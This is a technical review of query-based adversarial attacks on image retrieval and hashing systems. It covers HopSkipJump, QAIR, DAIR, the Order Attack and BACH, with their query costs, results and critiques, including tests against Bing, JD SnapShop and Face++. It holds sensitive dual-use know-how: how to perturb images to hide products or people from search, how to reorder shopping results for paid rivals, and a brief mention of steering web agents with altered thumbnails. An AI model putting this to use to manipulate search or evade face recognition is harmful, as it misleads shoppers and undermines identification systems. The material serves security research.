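Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a quantity that does have a slope. Their method, OptAttack, searches over directions instead of images. For a direction θ, it defines

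g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ succeeds.

Here g(θ) is the distance from the original image x to the boundary along the direction θ. A small change in θ usually changes this distance only slightly, so g is continuous in most cases even though φ is not. The attack looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest.

To measure g, the attacker moves along θ until a query succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last failure and the first success. If the interval is 0.8 wide, ten halvings locate the boundary to within 0.001. OptAttack measures g for 20 slightly different directions at every step, and each measurement can take tens of queries.

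### One query per direction

In *Sign-OPT*, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) saw that the attacker only needs to know whether the boundary is nearer in a new direction, not how much nearer, and can find out with one query. Suppose the boundary lies at distance 3.0 along the current direction. The attacker sends the image at distance 3.0 along the new direction. If it succeeds, the boundary there is closer than 3.0; otherwise it is further away. Sign-OPT runs this test on 200 random directions, combines the results into an estimate of the gradient of g, and turns θ accordingly.

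*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) again attacks images. Each round begins with a binary search between a successful image and the original, which ends at an image x′ just on the successful side of the boundary. The attacker then sends trial images x′ + δu, where u is a random direction and δ is small, using 100 trials in the first round and more in later ones. The average of φ(x′ + δu)·u over these trials points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region where attacks succeed. The attacker moves from x′ in that direction, halving the step until the image succeeds, and then searches back towards the original. If the boundary is not perpendicular to the line between x′ and the original, the new crossing point is closer to the original than x′ was.

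The trials are informative because the point lies on the boundary, where about half of them succeed. Further away, they would all have the same result. At a flat boundary, a yes-or-no answer is nearly as informative as a graded one. With B directions and D pixel values, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about √(2B/πD), which is about 20% lower than the √(B/D) for an attacker who can measure the slope along each direction exactly. For 100 directions and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, both cosines are between 0.02 and 0.03. Most of the extra queries in a decision-based attack must therefore come from starting with a huge perturbation and searching for the boundary again in every round.

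These improvements saved many queries in attacks on classifiers. Cheng, Singh and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and counted an attack as successful when the l2 norm of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes) was below 3.0. That is about two steps per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. After 30,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 50% of images and OptAttack on 14%. After 160,000, the rates were 90% and 34%. In a separate comparison on smaller images, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries.

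HopSkipJump's results under the l-infinity norm are easier to compare with QAIR's budget of 0.05. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attacked 100 ImageNet images, and the median of the largest pixel change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. OptAttack's median was 0.248 after 20,000 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still describes attacks that estimate the boundary's direction as typically needing substantial query budgets.

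### The same attacks on retrieval

On retrieval, HopSkipJump did not bring most images within a budget of 0.05 well before 10,000 queries, although the classifier results suggested it would. Li and colleagues ran all three attacks under the same conditions as QAIR, except that each had up to 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries, which for QAIR excludes the crawl.

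| Attack | CUB-200 | SOP | In-Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptAttack | 0.04, 9,708 | 0.288, 7,931 | 0.948, 3,017 |
| Sign-OPT | 0, 8,833 | 0.372, 6,746 | 0.492, 5,564 |
| HopSkipJump | 0, 10,000 | 0.420, 5,888 | 0.472, 5,379 |
| QAIR | 0.69, 93 | 0.904, 35 | 0.916, 35 |

Li and colleagues report that the decision-based attacks removed the whole top K in most cases, but their success rates were low because the perturbation was usually still much larger than ε when the queries ran out. The same attacks therefore look strong when measured by recall. On SOP, HopSkipJump lowered Recall@10 from 0.816 to zero, while QAIR lowered it to 0.064. On CUB-200, all three decision-based attacks lowered Recall@1 further than QAIR did. Those figures come from images that were often altered far more than QAIR's budget allows, so they don't show that the decision-based attacks are stronger. QAIR had a higher success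 rate than they did at every perturbation budget that Li and colleagues tested on CUB-200.

The averages also suggest that HopSkipJump succeeded either almost at once or not at all, with the last 9,800 of its 10,000 queries adding hardly any successes. On CUB-200 every attack failed and the average was exactly 10,000, so a failed run evidently used the whole limit. On SOP, 145 of the 250 attacks failed. Subtracting their 1.45 million queries from the total leaves about 210 for each success, and the same calculation for In-Shop also gives 210. A single round takes roughly that many queries, with its 100 trial directions and two binary searches of up to 35 queries each.

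This pattern is odd because HopSkipJump kept improving up to 20,000 queries on classifiers. Li and colleagues don't discuss it, but rounding could explain it. HopSkipJump's published rule sets the length of a trial step to the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. At a distance of 0.5, that is about three millionths, while one step on the scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.004. An ordinary image file can't store such a small change. QAIR rounds its images before sending them, and if Li and colleagues rounded HopSkipJump's queries too, most of its trials would have been identical. In any case, an attacker who uploads ordinary files to a real service has to take larger trial steps than the published rule prescribes.

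The choice of norm may also matter. OptAttack and Sign-OPT were built mainly to reduce the l2 norm, while HopSkipJump has versions for both the l2 and l∞ norms. A perturbation with a small l2 norm can still change a few pixels by more than 0.05, which would count as a failure here. Li and colleagues don't say which versions they ran.

QAIR's advantage in the table could come from its graded loss, its substitute model or both, since the decision-based attacks have neither. A closer comparison is with QAIR's weakest version, which has a graded loss but uses random directions. It scored 0.01, 0.48 and 0.31 on the three datasets within 200 queries. HopSkipJump's successful attacks took about as many queries, and neither attack is clearly better. On the shopping datasets, most of QAIR's advantage therefore comes from the substitute model rather than the graded loss.

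The exception is OptAttack on In-Shop, which succeeded on 237 of 250 images, compared with 229 for QAIR. But OptAttack used about 75 times as many queries, even counting each image's share of QAIR's crawl. A patient attacker might accept that, since 3,017 queries at 500 a day take about six days. The result is hard to explain, though, because OptAttack was the weakest of the three decision-based attacks on SOP, the other shopping dataset. Sign-OPT, which improves on OptAttack by a wide margin on classifiers, also reached only 0.492 on In-Shop. Unless the experiment is repeated, the result is weak evidence that OptAttack suits retrieval.

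### Just outside the top results

Success rate may overstate the damage a decision-based attack does, because the attack keeps shrinking the perturbation until the image is only just on the successful side of the boundary. In retrieval, this means at least one of the original results ranks just below the cut-off.

The In-Shop figures show this clearly because the cut-off of 16 falls between two reported values of K. After OptAttack, Recall@10 was 0.020 but Recall@20 was 0.564, so for more than half of the attacked images, the first correct product ranked between 11th and 20th. After QAIR, Recall@20 was only 0.132.

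QAIR avoids this to some extent because its directions push the image's embedding away from those of the original results, and it does not need to shrink the perturbation once it is within the budget. A decision-based attacker could get a similar margin with a stricter success criterion, such as requiring the first 50 results to change when only the first 16 matter. The boundary would then be further from the original image, so the attack would need a larger perturbation.

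### DAIR: smoothing the step

*DAIR* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a decision-based attack designed specifically for retrieval, with the same goal as QAIR's. The attack deals with the step function by optimising a smoothed utility function, which measures how well the attack is doing.

Adding noise is a common way to smooth a step function. The attacker sends many noisy copies of an image and records the share that succeed. *SurFree* (Maho, 2021) notes that an earlier attack on classifiers used noisy copies to turn yes-or-no answers into something like a score. If the boundary is flat and lies one standard deviation of the noise away from the image, about 16% of the copies will cross it. If the image moves to 0.8 standard deviations away, the share rises to 21%, so the attacker can tell that the move helped even though both images fail. At five standard deviations, only about three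 copies in ten million succeed, and the function is practically constant again.

Lu, DAIR's second author, calls the underlying method a projected natural evolutionary strategy in the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Attacks and Defences For Image Retrieval Systems*. It estimates a gradient from randomly perturbed copies of the image, much as random gradient-free estimation does. "Projected" means that it clips the image back into the permitted region after each step.

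Trying purely random perturbations would waste queries, so DAIR, like QAIR, uses a surrogate (substitute) model to choose which ones to try. Lu also mentions an "average dropout" technique. Dropout normally means switching off random parts of a network, so averaging over several such versions would make the perturbation directions less dependent on the quirks of one surrogate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues report that DAIR clearly outperformed the best existing decision-based attacks on benchmark datasets. Given the results above, this would be fairly easy if the other attacks had no substitute model to guide them. A comparison with QAIR would be more informative, but the two papers appeared within months of each other in 2021.

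Li and colleagues say they made the "first attempt" at query-based attacks on image retrieval, and Chen, Lu and colleagues say the same of a query-efficient decision-based framework for such attacks. The claims are compatible if QAIR counts as score-based, as it does under the definitions used here. However, Li and colleagues describe any black-box attack on retrieval as a kind of decision-based attack, because the system returns only its final list and no scores. In that looser sense, the claims overlap. DAIR may be decision-based only in the looser sense, if its utility function depends on how many original results remain.

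### DAIR on Bing and Face++

Chen, Lu and colleagues also successfully attacked two commercial services with several hundred queries: Bing Visual Search and the face search of Face++, a Chinese face-recognition platform. In their Bing example, an altered picture of a wardrobe returned carpets. The Face++ test extends the threat from product search to face search, where an attack can keep the system from finding the right person.

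QAIR needed an average of 33 queries on Bing, about a tenth of DAIR's figure, but the two attacks were tested under different conditions, so the counts don't measure their relative efficiency. QAIR's test required the first 100 results to change and allowed any pixel value to move by 0.1. DAIR's benchmark plots use a distortion threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which can't be a limit on the largest pixel change, because that would be less than a hundredth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. If it is a limit on the mean squared change, a typical pixel value may move by only 0.005. Changing every value by 0.05, the most that QAIR's smaller benchmark limit allows, would produce a mean squared change 100 times that threshold. An attack under such a tight limit could reasonably need several hundred queries where QAIR needed 33.

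## The Order Attack: reordering results on a shopping site

The Order Attack, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes the order of a chosen set of results while keeping them on the page, whereas QAIR and DAIR succeed when the original results disappear. As in those attacks, the attacker perturbs the query image and sees only a ranked list. Each order requires the image's embedding to be in a particular region, so moving it away from its original position is no longer enough.

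### The goal

The attacker picks k products from the visible results and chooses the order they should appear in. Other products may appear between them. In the paper's main example, products A, B, C, D and E hold the first five places, and the attacker wants the order A, E, D, C, B.

Zhou and colleagues describe how someone might profit from the Order Attack. Product A is a best-seller, and the makers of its rivals B and C pay the attacker. The attacker sets up a website that appears to promote A, but every picture of A on it carries a perturbation. When a visitor clicks a picture to search the shop, the results show C first, then B, then A. Moving a product by a single place can matter, because the mobile version of Taobao, another Chinese shopping site, typically showed only four products per page, and the first was an advertisement.

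The scheme only affects customers who search with the attacker's picture. Sellers have an easier option because they control their own product photos. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) perturbs product images so that a recommendation system shows those products to more users. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) perturbs a product's thumbnail so that an AI agent browsing the web prefers it. Both attacks promote chosen items but do not try to put several items in a particular order.

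The order A, E, D, C, B sets one requirement for each of the ten pairs of products. The query must be nearer to A than to E, nearer to A than to D, and so on. For k products there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An attacker with the model's weights can measure how much the image violates each requirement and reduce the total by gradient descent, with a second loss term that keeps the products near the top. *QuadAttack* (2023) similarly forces a classifier's top labels into a chosen order, and it also needs the gradients. A black-box attacker can't measure the distances but can count how many pairs appear in the right order in the results.

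### Scoring a list

The Short-range Ranking Correlation scores each pair of chosen products +1 if they appear in the wanted order, and −1 if they appear in the wrong order or if either is missing from the visible list. The final score is the average over all pairs, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose the visible list has four places and the attacker wants the order C, A, B. In the table, n stands for any other product.

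| Visible list | C before A | C before B | A before B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, n | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.33 |
| A, C, n, B | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.33 |
| C, n, A, B | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| C, A, n, n | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| n, n, n, C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the fourth row, C and A are in the right order, but B has dropped out. Both of B's pairs count as failures, so the score is no better than the original list's in the first row. With five products, the score can be at most 0.2 if one is missing and −0.4 if two are. The penalty for missing products thus serves the purpose of the second loss term.

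If all the chosen products are visible, the score equals Kendall's rank correlation, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. A score of 0 means half the pairs are in the wanted order, as expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues drew a random target order for each attack, so the average score before any perturbation was 0.

Like QAIR's loss, this score changes in steps. With three products it can take only four values, and with five only eleven. If at most one chosen product is still visible, the score is −1, and small changes to the image usually leave it there. The attack should therefore start from the unaltered image, unlike a decision-based attack.

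### Orders that no image can produce

Some orders are impossible whatever the perturbation budget. Suppose the embedding of B is the midpoint of the embeddings of A and C. Let d be the query's distance from B, and s be B's distance from each of A and C. The average of the query's squared distances to A and C is then d² + s², which is more than d². At least one of A and C must therefore be further from the query than B, so B can never come last, as it would in the order A, C, B.

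*Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) studies how many ways a set of points can be ordered by distance from a moving viewpoint. For any two points, the perpendicular bisector separates the places nearer to one from those nearer to the other. If three points lie on a line, their bisectors are parallel and divide the space into four regions, so only four of the six orders can occur. All six can occur if the points form a triangle. A formula cited in the paper implies that n points in general position allow every order once the space has n − 1 dimensions. For 25 products, that is 24 dimensions, and a typical embedding has hundreds.

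An order should therefore rarely be strictly impossible, but it can require a query far from the products. Suppose A and C are two units apart and B is between them, a tenth of a unit off the line. A query on the perpendicular through the midpoint then has to be about five units from the line, on the side away from B, for B to come last. Many other products are likely to be closer to the query there, so A, B and C would no longer be on the page.

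The white-box results on Stanford Online Products (SOP) fit this account. With access to the gradients and no penalty for losing visibility, the attack on five products scored 0.932, so it could produce almost any order, but the products ended up at a mean rank of about 970. With the penalty weight used in the main experiments, the mean rank was 4.9 and the score fell to 0.448.

The attack also cannot rearrange products whose similarity scores remain tied. When Zhou and colleagues searched JD SnapShop with a photo of a machine-learning textbook, the products in places 22 to 50 all had the same score.

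### Five ways to search

The score needs an optimiser, a procedure that decides which perturbation to try next. Zhou and colleagues compared five, each with 1,000 queries per image:

- Random search draws each value of the perturbation independently between −ε and ε and keeps the best trial.
- Beta-Attack starts in the same way, but it has a separate probability distribution for each value and shifts these distributions towards perturbations that scored well.
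- Particle swarm optimisation moves 40 candidate images at once. It pulls each towards its own best position so far and towards the best that any of them has found.
- NES (natural evolution strategy), the kind of method that DAIR uses, estimates a gradient from 50 noisy copies of the image at each step.
- SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) works like NES, but it adds or subtracts a fixed amount at each value instead of drawing the noise from a bell curve.

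At 50 queries per step, NES and SPSA can take about 20 steps. To improve each gradient estimate, the attacker searches a smaller space, choosing 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers instead of 150,528 separate pixel values. The attacker stretches this small colour pattern over the whole image, so each number controls a patch about seven pixels wide. With 50 random directions, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient rises from about 0.02 to 0.13, counting only the part of the gradient that lies in the smaller space.

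The smaller search space helps every optimiser except particle swarm. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a visible list of 50, it raised the score from 0.176 to 0.287 for SPSA and from 0.192 to 0.283 for NES.

The next table gives the mean scores for five products on SOP, all with the smaller space. An unlimited list always includes all five products, but when the list has only five places, any other product that enters pushes one of them out.

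| Optimiser | Unlimited list, ε = 4/255 | Unlimited list, ε = 16/255 | Top 50, ε = 4/255 | Top 50, ε = 16/255 | Top 5, ε = 4/255 | Top 5, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.216 | 0.126 | 0.100 | 0.026 |
| Beta-Attack | 0.239 | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.119 | 0.106 | 0.025 |
| Particle swarm | 0.170 | 0.259 | 0.173 | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.031 |
| NES | 0.283 | 0.368 | 0.283 | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.030 |
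| SPSA | 0.284 | 0.318 | 0.287 | 0.303 | 0.154 | 0.144 |

The two methods that estimate gradients do best at 4/255, but their control is limited. A score of 0.287 means that about 64% of the pairs were in the wanted order, compared with 50% by chance. In a separate run of 1,000 SPSA attacks with a list of 50, only 66 put all five products in the wanted order. About eight would have had it from the start, because a random order of five products is correct once in 120 times. Those 66 attacks took 214 queries on average. If each of the others used its full 1,000 queries, the average over all attacks is about 948.

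More queries give diminishing returns. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, SPSA scored 0.292 after 100 queries, 0.407 after 1,000 and 0.433 after 10,000.

A ready-made substitute model doesn't seem to help either. Zhou and colleagues computed white-box attacks on one Fashion-MNIST network, where they scored 0.412. On a second network with the same architecture but different random starting weights, the same images scored 0.005. Two networks can place the same pictures close together and still rank the nearest ones differently. QAIR got most of its efficiency from a substitute, but it only had to push the image away from its neighbours. A substitute trained on the target's own rankings might do better at reordering, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one.

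### Why a larger budget hurts

For most of the optimisers, a larger perturbation budget raises the score when the list is unlimited and lowers it when the list is short. With a short list, the larger budget lowers the score that a nearly blind search finds in 1,000 queries. It can't lower the best possible score, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 16/255.

This effect is clearest with random search, which draws 3,072 independent values from the whole permitted range and so almost never produces a perturbation that is small everywhere. At 16/255, every trial is about eight times as strong as at 2/255 and tends to move the embedding much further. Ranks start at zero, so five products that haven't moved have a mean rank of 2. With an unlimited list, the mean rank of the five products was 2.6 at 2/255, 8.5 at 4/255, 86 at 8/255 and 650 at 16/255. The score rose only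 from 0.187 to 0.291, because the search pushed the products far down the list with little control over their order.

Reordering results requires more precise aim than removing them. Many directions lead out of a small neighbourhood, so a strong enough random push will often remove the original results. But the wanted order holds only in a region bounded by the perpendicular bisectors, and all five products stay visible only in the part of that region close to the original image. Large trial steps overshoot that part. They may also land where all five products have disappeared and the score is −1 in every direction, so the attacker can't tell which way to go back.

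SPSA is the exception in the table, with a score of 0.303 at 16/255 and a list of 50. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its noise is larger than that of NES and helps it escape local optima. Their settings suggest a different reason at large budgets. The noise in SPSA stays at 2/255, while the noise in NES grows in proportion to the budget. At 16/255, SPSA still tries small changes to the current image, while NES tests images at the edge of the budget. An attacker with a large budget should therefore keep the trial steps small.

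These mean ranks are also relevant to removal attacks such as QAIR because they measure how far random noise moves results, a control that QAIR's Bing test lacked. Coarse patterns move results much further than fine ones. When random search chose every pixel value separately, the mean rank at 16/255 was 118 instead of 650. But a few extreme cases can inflate a mean. With a list of 50, random search still averaged 0.126 at this budget, so for many images at least one of the 1,000 trials must have kept most of the products visible.

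### The test on JD SnapShop

The usable budget was even smaller on JD SnapShop's API, which returns a list of 50 products. Zhou and colleagues first ran 50 random-search attacks at each of five budgets and recorded what happened to the top five products.

| Budget | The five chosen products |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | The first seldom moves and the others change places slightly |
| 2/255 | Nearly all stay in the top 50, in a clearly different order |
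| 4/255 | Usually one to three stay |
| 8/255 | Usually none or one stays |
| 16/255 | Almost all disappear |

Products disappeared from the results even though the search penalised missing products. Random noise at 8/255, well below the 0.05 that QAIR allows on its benchmarks, usually removed at least four of the top five results from the first 50. These observations are informal, but they suggest that removing particular products from this service's results took little skill.

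The size of JD's gallery may explain why its search was so sensitive. *The Design and Implementation of a Real Time Visual Search System* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) puts the gallery at about 100 billion images, while the SOP test gallery has about 60,000. In a gallery that crowded, a small movement of the query can leave 50 new products closer to it than the original ones.

In the showcase attack, the query was a photo of traditional Han Chinese clothing. With a budget of 1/255, SPSA produced the order A, E, D, C, B after 200 queries, in less than three minutes. For the quantitative test, Zhou and colleagues cut the limit to 100 queries per attack because of JD's daily cap. They used random SOP images and random target orders, and ran the same test on Bing Visual Search. Bing's results hardly changed at 1/255, so they used 8/255 there.

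| Service | Products | Attacks | Mean score | Median score | Pairs in the wanted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD, ε = 1/255 | 5 | 204 | 0.390 | 0.400 | 70% |
| JD, ε = 1/255 | 10 | 200 | 0.187 | 0.200 | 59% |
| JD, ε = 1/255 | 25 | 153 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 52% |
| Bing, ε = 8/255 | 5 | 105 | 0.452 | 0.600 | 73% |
| Bing, ε = 8/255 | 10 | 95 | 0.152 | 0.156 | 58% |
| Bing, ε = 8/255 | 25 | 93 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 50% |

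With five products, the attack put about seven of the ten pairs in the intended order, compared with five by chance. With 25 products, the JD attack put about six more of the 300 pairs in the intended order than chance would, and the Bing attack did no better than chance. The best JD attack on five products reached a perfect score, but one or two of the 204 random orders would have been correct before the attack began. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many attacks produced the full intended order on either service.

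The test may understate what an attacker could do on this API. At 50 queries per step, a limit of 100 allows only two gradient estimates. The API also returned a similarity score for every product, which Zhou and colleagues ignored because other services may not provide one. With those scores, an attacker could see the gap between two products' scores shrink before the products changed places.

However, the test may overstate the effect on shoppers. According to the 2019 description of JD's system, the shopping app first found the most similar products and then ranked them by sales, praise, price and other attributes. A perturbed photo can change which products reach the ranking step, but not how well they sell or what they cost. If the app still works this way, an attacker who controls the order of the API's results has less control over the order customers see.

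## BACH: estimating gradients from hash codes

QAIR and the Order Attack compute a number from the list of retrieved pictures, while BACH, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2023, uses hash codes. The attacker submits an image, reads the network's code for it and uses Hamming distances between codes as the graded signal, so BACH is a score-based attack. It mainly targets cross-modal systems, where one network encodes images and another encodes text into codes of the same length, so that a photo of a flower retrieves passages about flowers. Zhang and colleagues also attack ordinary image-to-image hashing. They perturb only images, because people can easily spot changes to text.

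### A near item and a far item

The attacker begins with M random image-text pairs, 500 in the main experiments, and obtains the codes of all the images and texts. For each image, the attacker picks the text in this sample at the smallest Hamming distance as the positive p, and the text at the largest distance as the negative n. For image-to-image search, other images take the place of the texts. The attacker needs no labels, because the target's codes determine which items are near and which are far.

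If b is the code of the perturbed image and D the Hamming distance, the loss is

L = max(0, D(b, n) − D(b, p) + κ),

where κ is a margin of zero or more. This is the training triplet loss with p and n swapped, so lowering it pushes the image away from its nearest text and towards its farthest one.

The 8-bit query from the first section, 10110010, is at distance 2 from gallery image A (10010110) and distance 5 from image B (00001011). With A as p, B as n and κ = 0, the loss is 3. If the query's eighth bit flips to 1, it matches n instead of p, so the distance to n falls to 4, the distance to p rises to 3, and the loss drops to 1. If the third bit flips instead, both distances fall by one and the loss stays at 3, because p and n have the same third bit. Only flipping a bit where p and n differ can change the loss, and each of these flips changes it by two until the loss reaches zero.

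### When no bit flips

BACH lowers this loss with random gradient-free estimation, using 50 random directions per step and a trial size σ of 0.01. Many trials leave the hash code unchanged because no network output crosses zero.

Suppose the eighth output is −0.05 and a random trial moves it up or down with a standard deviation of 0.02. Flipping the bit then takes an increase of at least 2.5 standard deviations, which happens in about 0.6% of trials. The chance that none of the 50 trials flips the bit is 73%. If the other outputs are further from zero, nearly three steps in four use 51 queries and give an estimate of exactly zero. When one trial flips the bit, the image moves along that trial's direction. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the cosine between this direction and the output's true gradient is only about 0.007, compared with 0.02 for an estimate from 50 graded answers.

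The signal improves as the output approaches zero. At −0.02, about eight of the 50 trials flip the bit. BACH also uses Adam, an optimiser that averages over recent gradients, so after a successful trial the image keeps moving even if the next few estimates are zero. Unlike QAIR, BACH doesn't lengthen the trial step when nothing changes.

Training makes the flat stretches longer. In *Efficient Cross-Modal Retrieval via Deep Binary Hashing and Quantization* (2022), for example, the training loss penalises the squared gap between each output and its bit, which pushes outputs away from zero and towards +1 or −1. Zhou, Xu and colleagues say this insensitivity to small changes is one reason effective adversarial examples against hashing are hard to produce (*Frequency Domain Adversarial Attacks on Deep Cross-Modal Hashing*, 2025).

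This problem may not have arisen in BACH's experiments, however. Zhang and colleagues apply the sign function when they build the triplets, but leave it out of the formulas for the codes in the loss. If the loss uses the raw outputs, moving the eighth output from −0.05 to −0.03 lowers the loss by 0.02 even though no bit flips. Nearly every trial then gives the attacker some information. But a search system needs only the bits, so reading the raw outputs requires even more access than reading hash codes.

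The size of the perturbations is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues set an l-infinity limit but give no value for ε. They write each pixel as (tanh w + 1)/2 and adjust w, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 but doesn't keep them close to the original. The published algorithm has no step that clips the image to the l-infinity limit.

### Chance level on each dataset

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, six for image-to-image search and seven for image-to-text. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the mAP of ADSH, a supervised hashing network, from 0.88 to 0.15. On MIRFlickr-25K, the mAP of DJSRH, which learns without labels, fell only from 0.66 to 0.60. The two datasets have very different chance levels, so these drops are not directly comparable.

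CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small photographs in ten equal classes, so a random order scores about 0.10. MIRFlickr-25K contains 25,000 Flickr photographs with tags and 24 possible labels. The average image has 3.7 labels, and an image and a text usually count as similar on such datasets if they share at least one. When *Efficient Cross-Modal Retrieval via Deep Binary Hashing and Quantization* paired images with texts at random, about 53% of the pairs counted as similar on MIRFlickr and 31% on the 21-label version of NUS-WIDE, a larger collection of web images. A random order should therefore score about 0.53 and 0.31 on these datasets.

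The last column of the table shows how much of each model's advantage over chance the attack removed.

| Dataset and task | Model, code length | mAP before | mAP after | Chance | Advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, image to image | ADSH, 12 bits | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 94% |
| NUS-WIDE, image to image | ADSH, 32 bits | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.31 | All |
| MIRFlickr, image to text | AGAH, 32 bits | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 71% |
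| MIRFlickr, image to text | DJSRH, 16 bits | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 46% |
| NUS-WIDE, image to text | DCMH, 32 bits | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 63% |
| NUS-WIDE, image to text | DJSRH, 16 bits | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 33% |

These percentages are approximate. For instance, Zhang and colleagues drew their NUS-WIDE image-to-text queries evenly across labels, so chance level there is probably somewhat below 0.31.

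DJSRH's mAP drops only slightly on MIRFlickr, mostly because it was already low before the attack. The five models tested there at every code length had mAP between 0.64 and 0.78 before the attack and between 0.59 and 0.64 after it. The attack leaves image-to-text search clearly better than chance, while it brings image-to-image search close to chance or slightly below. An attack that ranked every irrelevant text first could in principle push mAP on MIRFlickr much lower, to roughly 0.33.

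Image size may explain part of the difference. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, so 50 graded trials give an estimate whose cosine to the true gradient is about 0.13, about seven times the value at 224 by 224. Image size can't explain all of it, because image-to-image search on NUS-WIDE, which has larger photographs, also fell to about chance. The hinge may also matter. With κ at zero, the loss stops decreasing once the image is as close to its farthest text as to its nearest, which could leave some relevant texts fairly high in the ranking.

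The results are all averages of ranking quality (mAP, and NDCG for some models). They don't show how many images lost all their original top results, so they can't be converted into QAIR's success rate.

### CMLA and AACH

Zhang and colleagues compare BACH with two earlier attacks on cross-modal hashing. *Cross-Modal Learning with Adversarial Samples* (Li, Deng and colleagues) introduces CMLA, a white-box attack that uses the model's exact gradients. *Adversarial Attack on Deep Cross-Modal Hamming Retrieval* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduces AACH, a black-box attack that computes its perturbations on a substitute model. The table gives mAP for image-to-text search with 32-bit codes, and a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

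| Dataset | Model | No attack | CMLA | AACH | BACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRFlickr | DCMH | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| MIRFlickr | PRDH | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| MIRFlickr | SSAH | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| MIRFlickr | CMHH | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| NUS-WIDE | DCMH | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| NUS-WIDE | PRDH | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| NUS-WIDE | SSAH | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
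| NUS-WIDE | CMHH | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

BACH and AACH look about equally strong, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that BACH is stronger on both datasets. BACH has the lower score in five of the eight rows, but the two attacks differ by only 0.01 in five rows and tie in one. BACH's own scores vary by more than that, since it brought PRDH on NUS-WIDE down to 0.42 in the tests of its settings, compared with 0.49 here.

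They also describe BACH as comparable to CMLA. CMLA is clearly stronger in some rows, such as DCMH on MIRFlickr, even though it tries to keep image-to-image results intact while disrupting image-to-text results, because an error in only one kind of search is harder to notice. Because of this restriction, its results don't show how much damage an unrestricted white-box attack could do.

The CMLA figures may not all come from matching conditions either. Li and colleagues themselves reported 0.665 for SSAH on MIRFlickr and 0.460 on NUS-WIDE, but their copies of SSAH also scored higher before the attack, at 0.805 and 0.660. They limited image perturbations to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Without the corresponding limit for BACH, a reader can't tell whether it needed larger changes to get similar results.

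AACH attacked cross-modal retrieval in a black-box setting two years before BACH, as Zhang and colleagues' own comparison shows, although they call BACH the first such attack. Li and colleagues had already used triplets to push images away from positive items and towards negative ones. BACH is distinctive in applying this kind of loss to gradients estimated directly from the target.

### How many queries BACH needs

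Zhang and colleagues say that BACH works with "limited queries" but give no total. At 51 queries per step and 800 steps, their main experiments would take 40,800 queries per image, or more than 20 million for 500 images.

The BACH paper's figure for "adversarial queries" is M, the number of image-text pairs in the initial sample. Encoding 500 images and 500 texts takes 1,000 queries, and the same sample works for every image in it. Estimating gradients takes far more queries than this.

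The next table compares the two settings to show where the queries help. It gives the attacked mAP with 32-bit codes, averaged over the same four models on both datasets. Without an attack, the average is 0.67.

| Pairs in the sample | Steps | One-off queries | Queries per image | Mean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 400 | 40,800 | 0.59 |
| 300 | 800 | 600 | 40,800 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 300 | 1,000 | 15,300 | 0.57 |
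| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 25,500 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 800 | 1,000 | 40,800 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 40,800 | 0.52 |

The last 300 of the 800 steps use 15,300 queries per image and lower the mean score by only 0.01. Zhang and colleagues call this gain insignificant, yet they choose 800 steps as the best value and justify the choice by noting that services often limit queries, which is a reason to stop at 500. By contrast, increasing the sample from 200 pairs to 500 uses only 600 more queries in total and lowers the score by 0.07.

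The sample size has an oddly large effect. If 32-bit codes were random, the farthest of 200 texts would be about 24 bits away and the farthest of 500 about 25, so a larger sample would hardly change n. Real codes cluster by subject, but 200 texts should cover most of the common subjects.

Later work has mostly tried to avoid this burden. *Cross-Gen* (2025) also queries the target to build triplets, taking the ten nearest and ten farthest items for each query. It then uses the target model itself to train a network that produces perturbations in one pass. This removes the separate search for each image but requires white-box access. Gang Zhou, who co-wrote BACH, has turned to substitute models. Zhou and colleagues call transfer attacks the most promising black-box approach in their 2025 paper.

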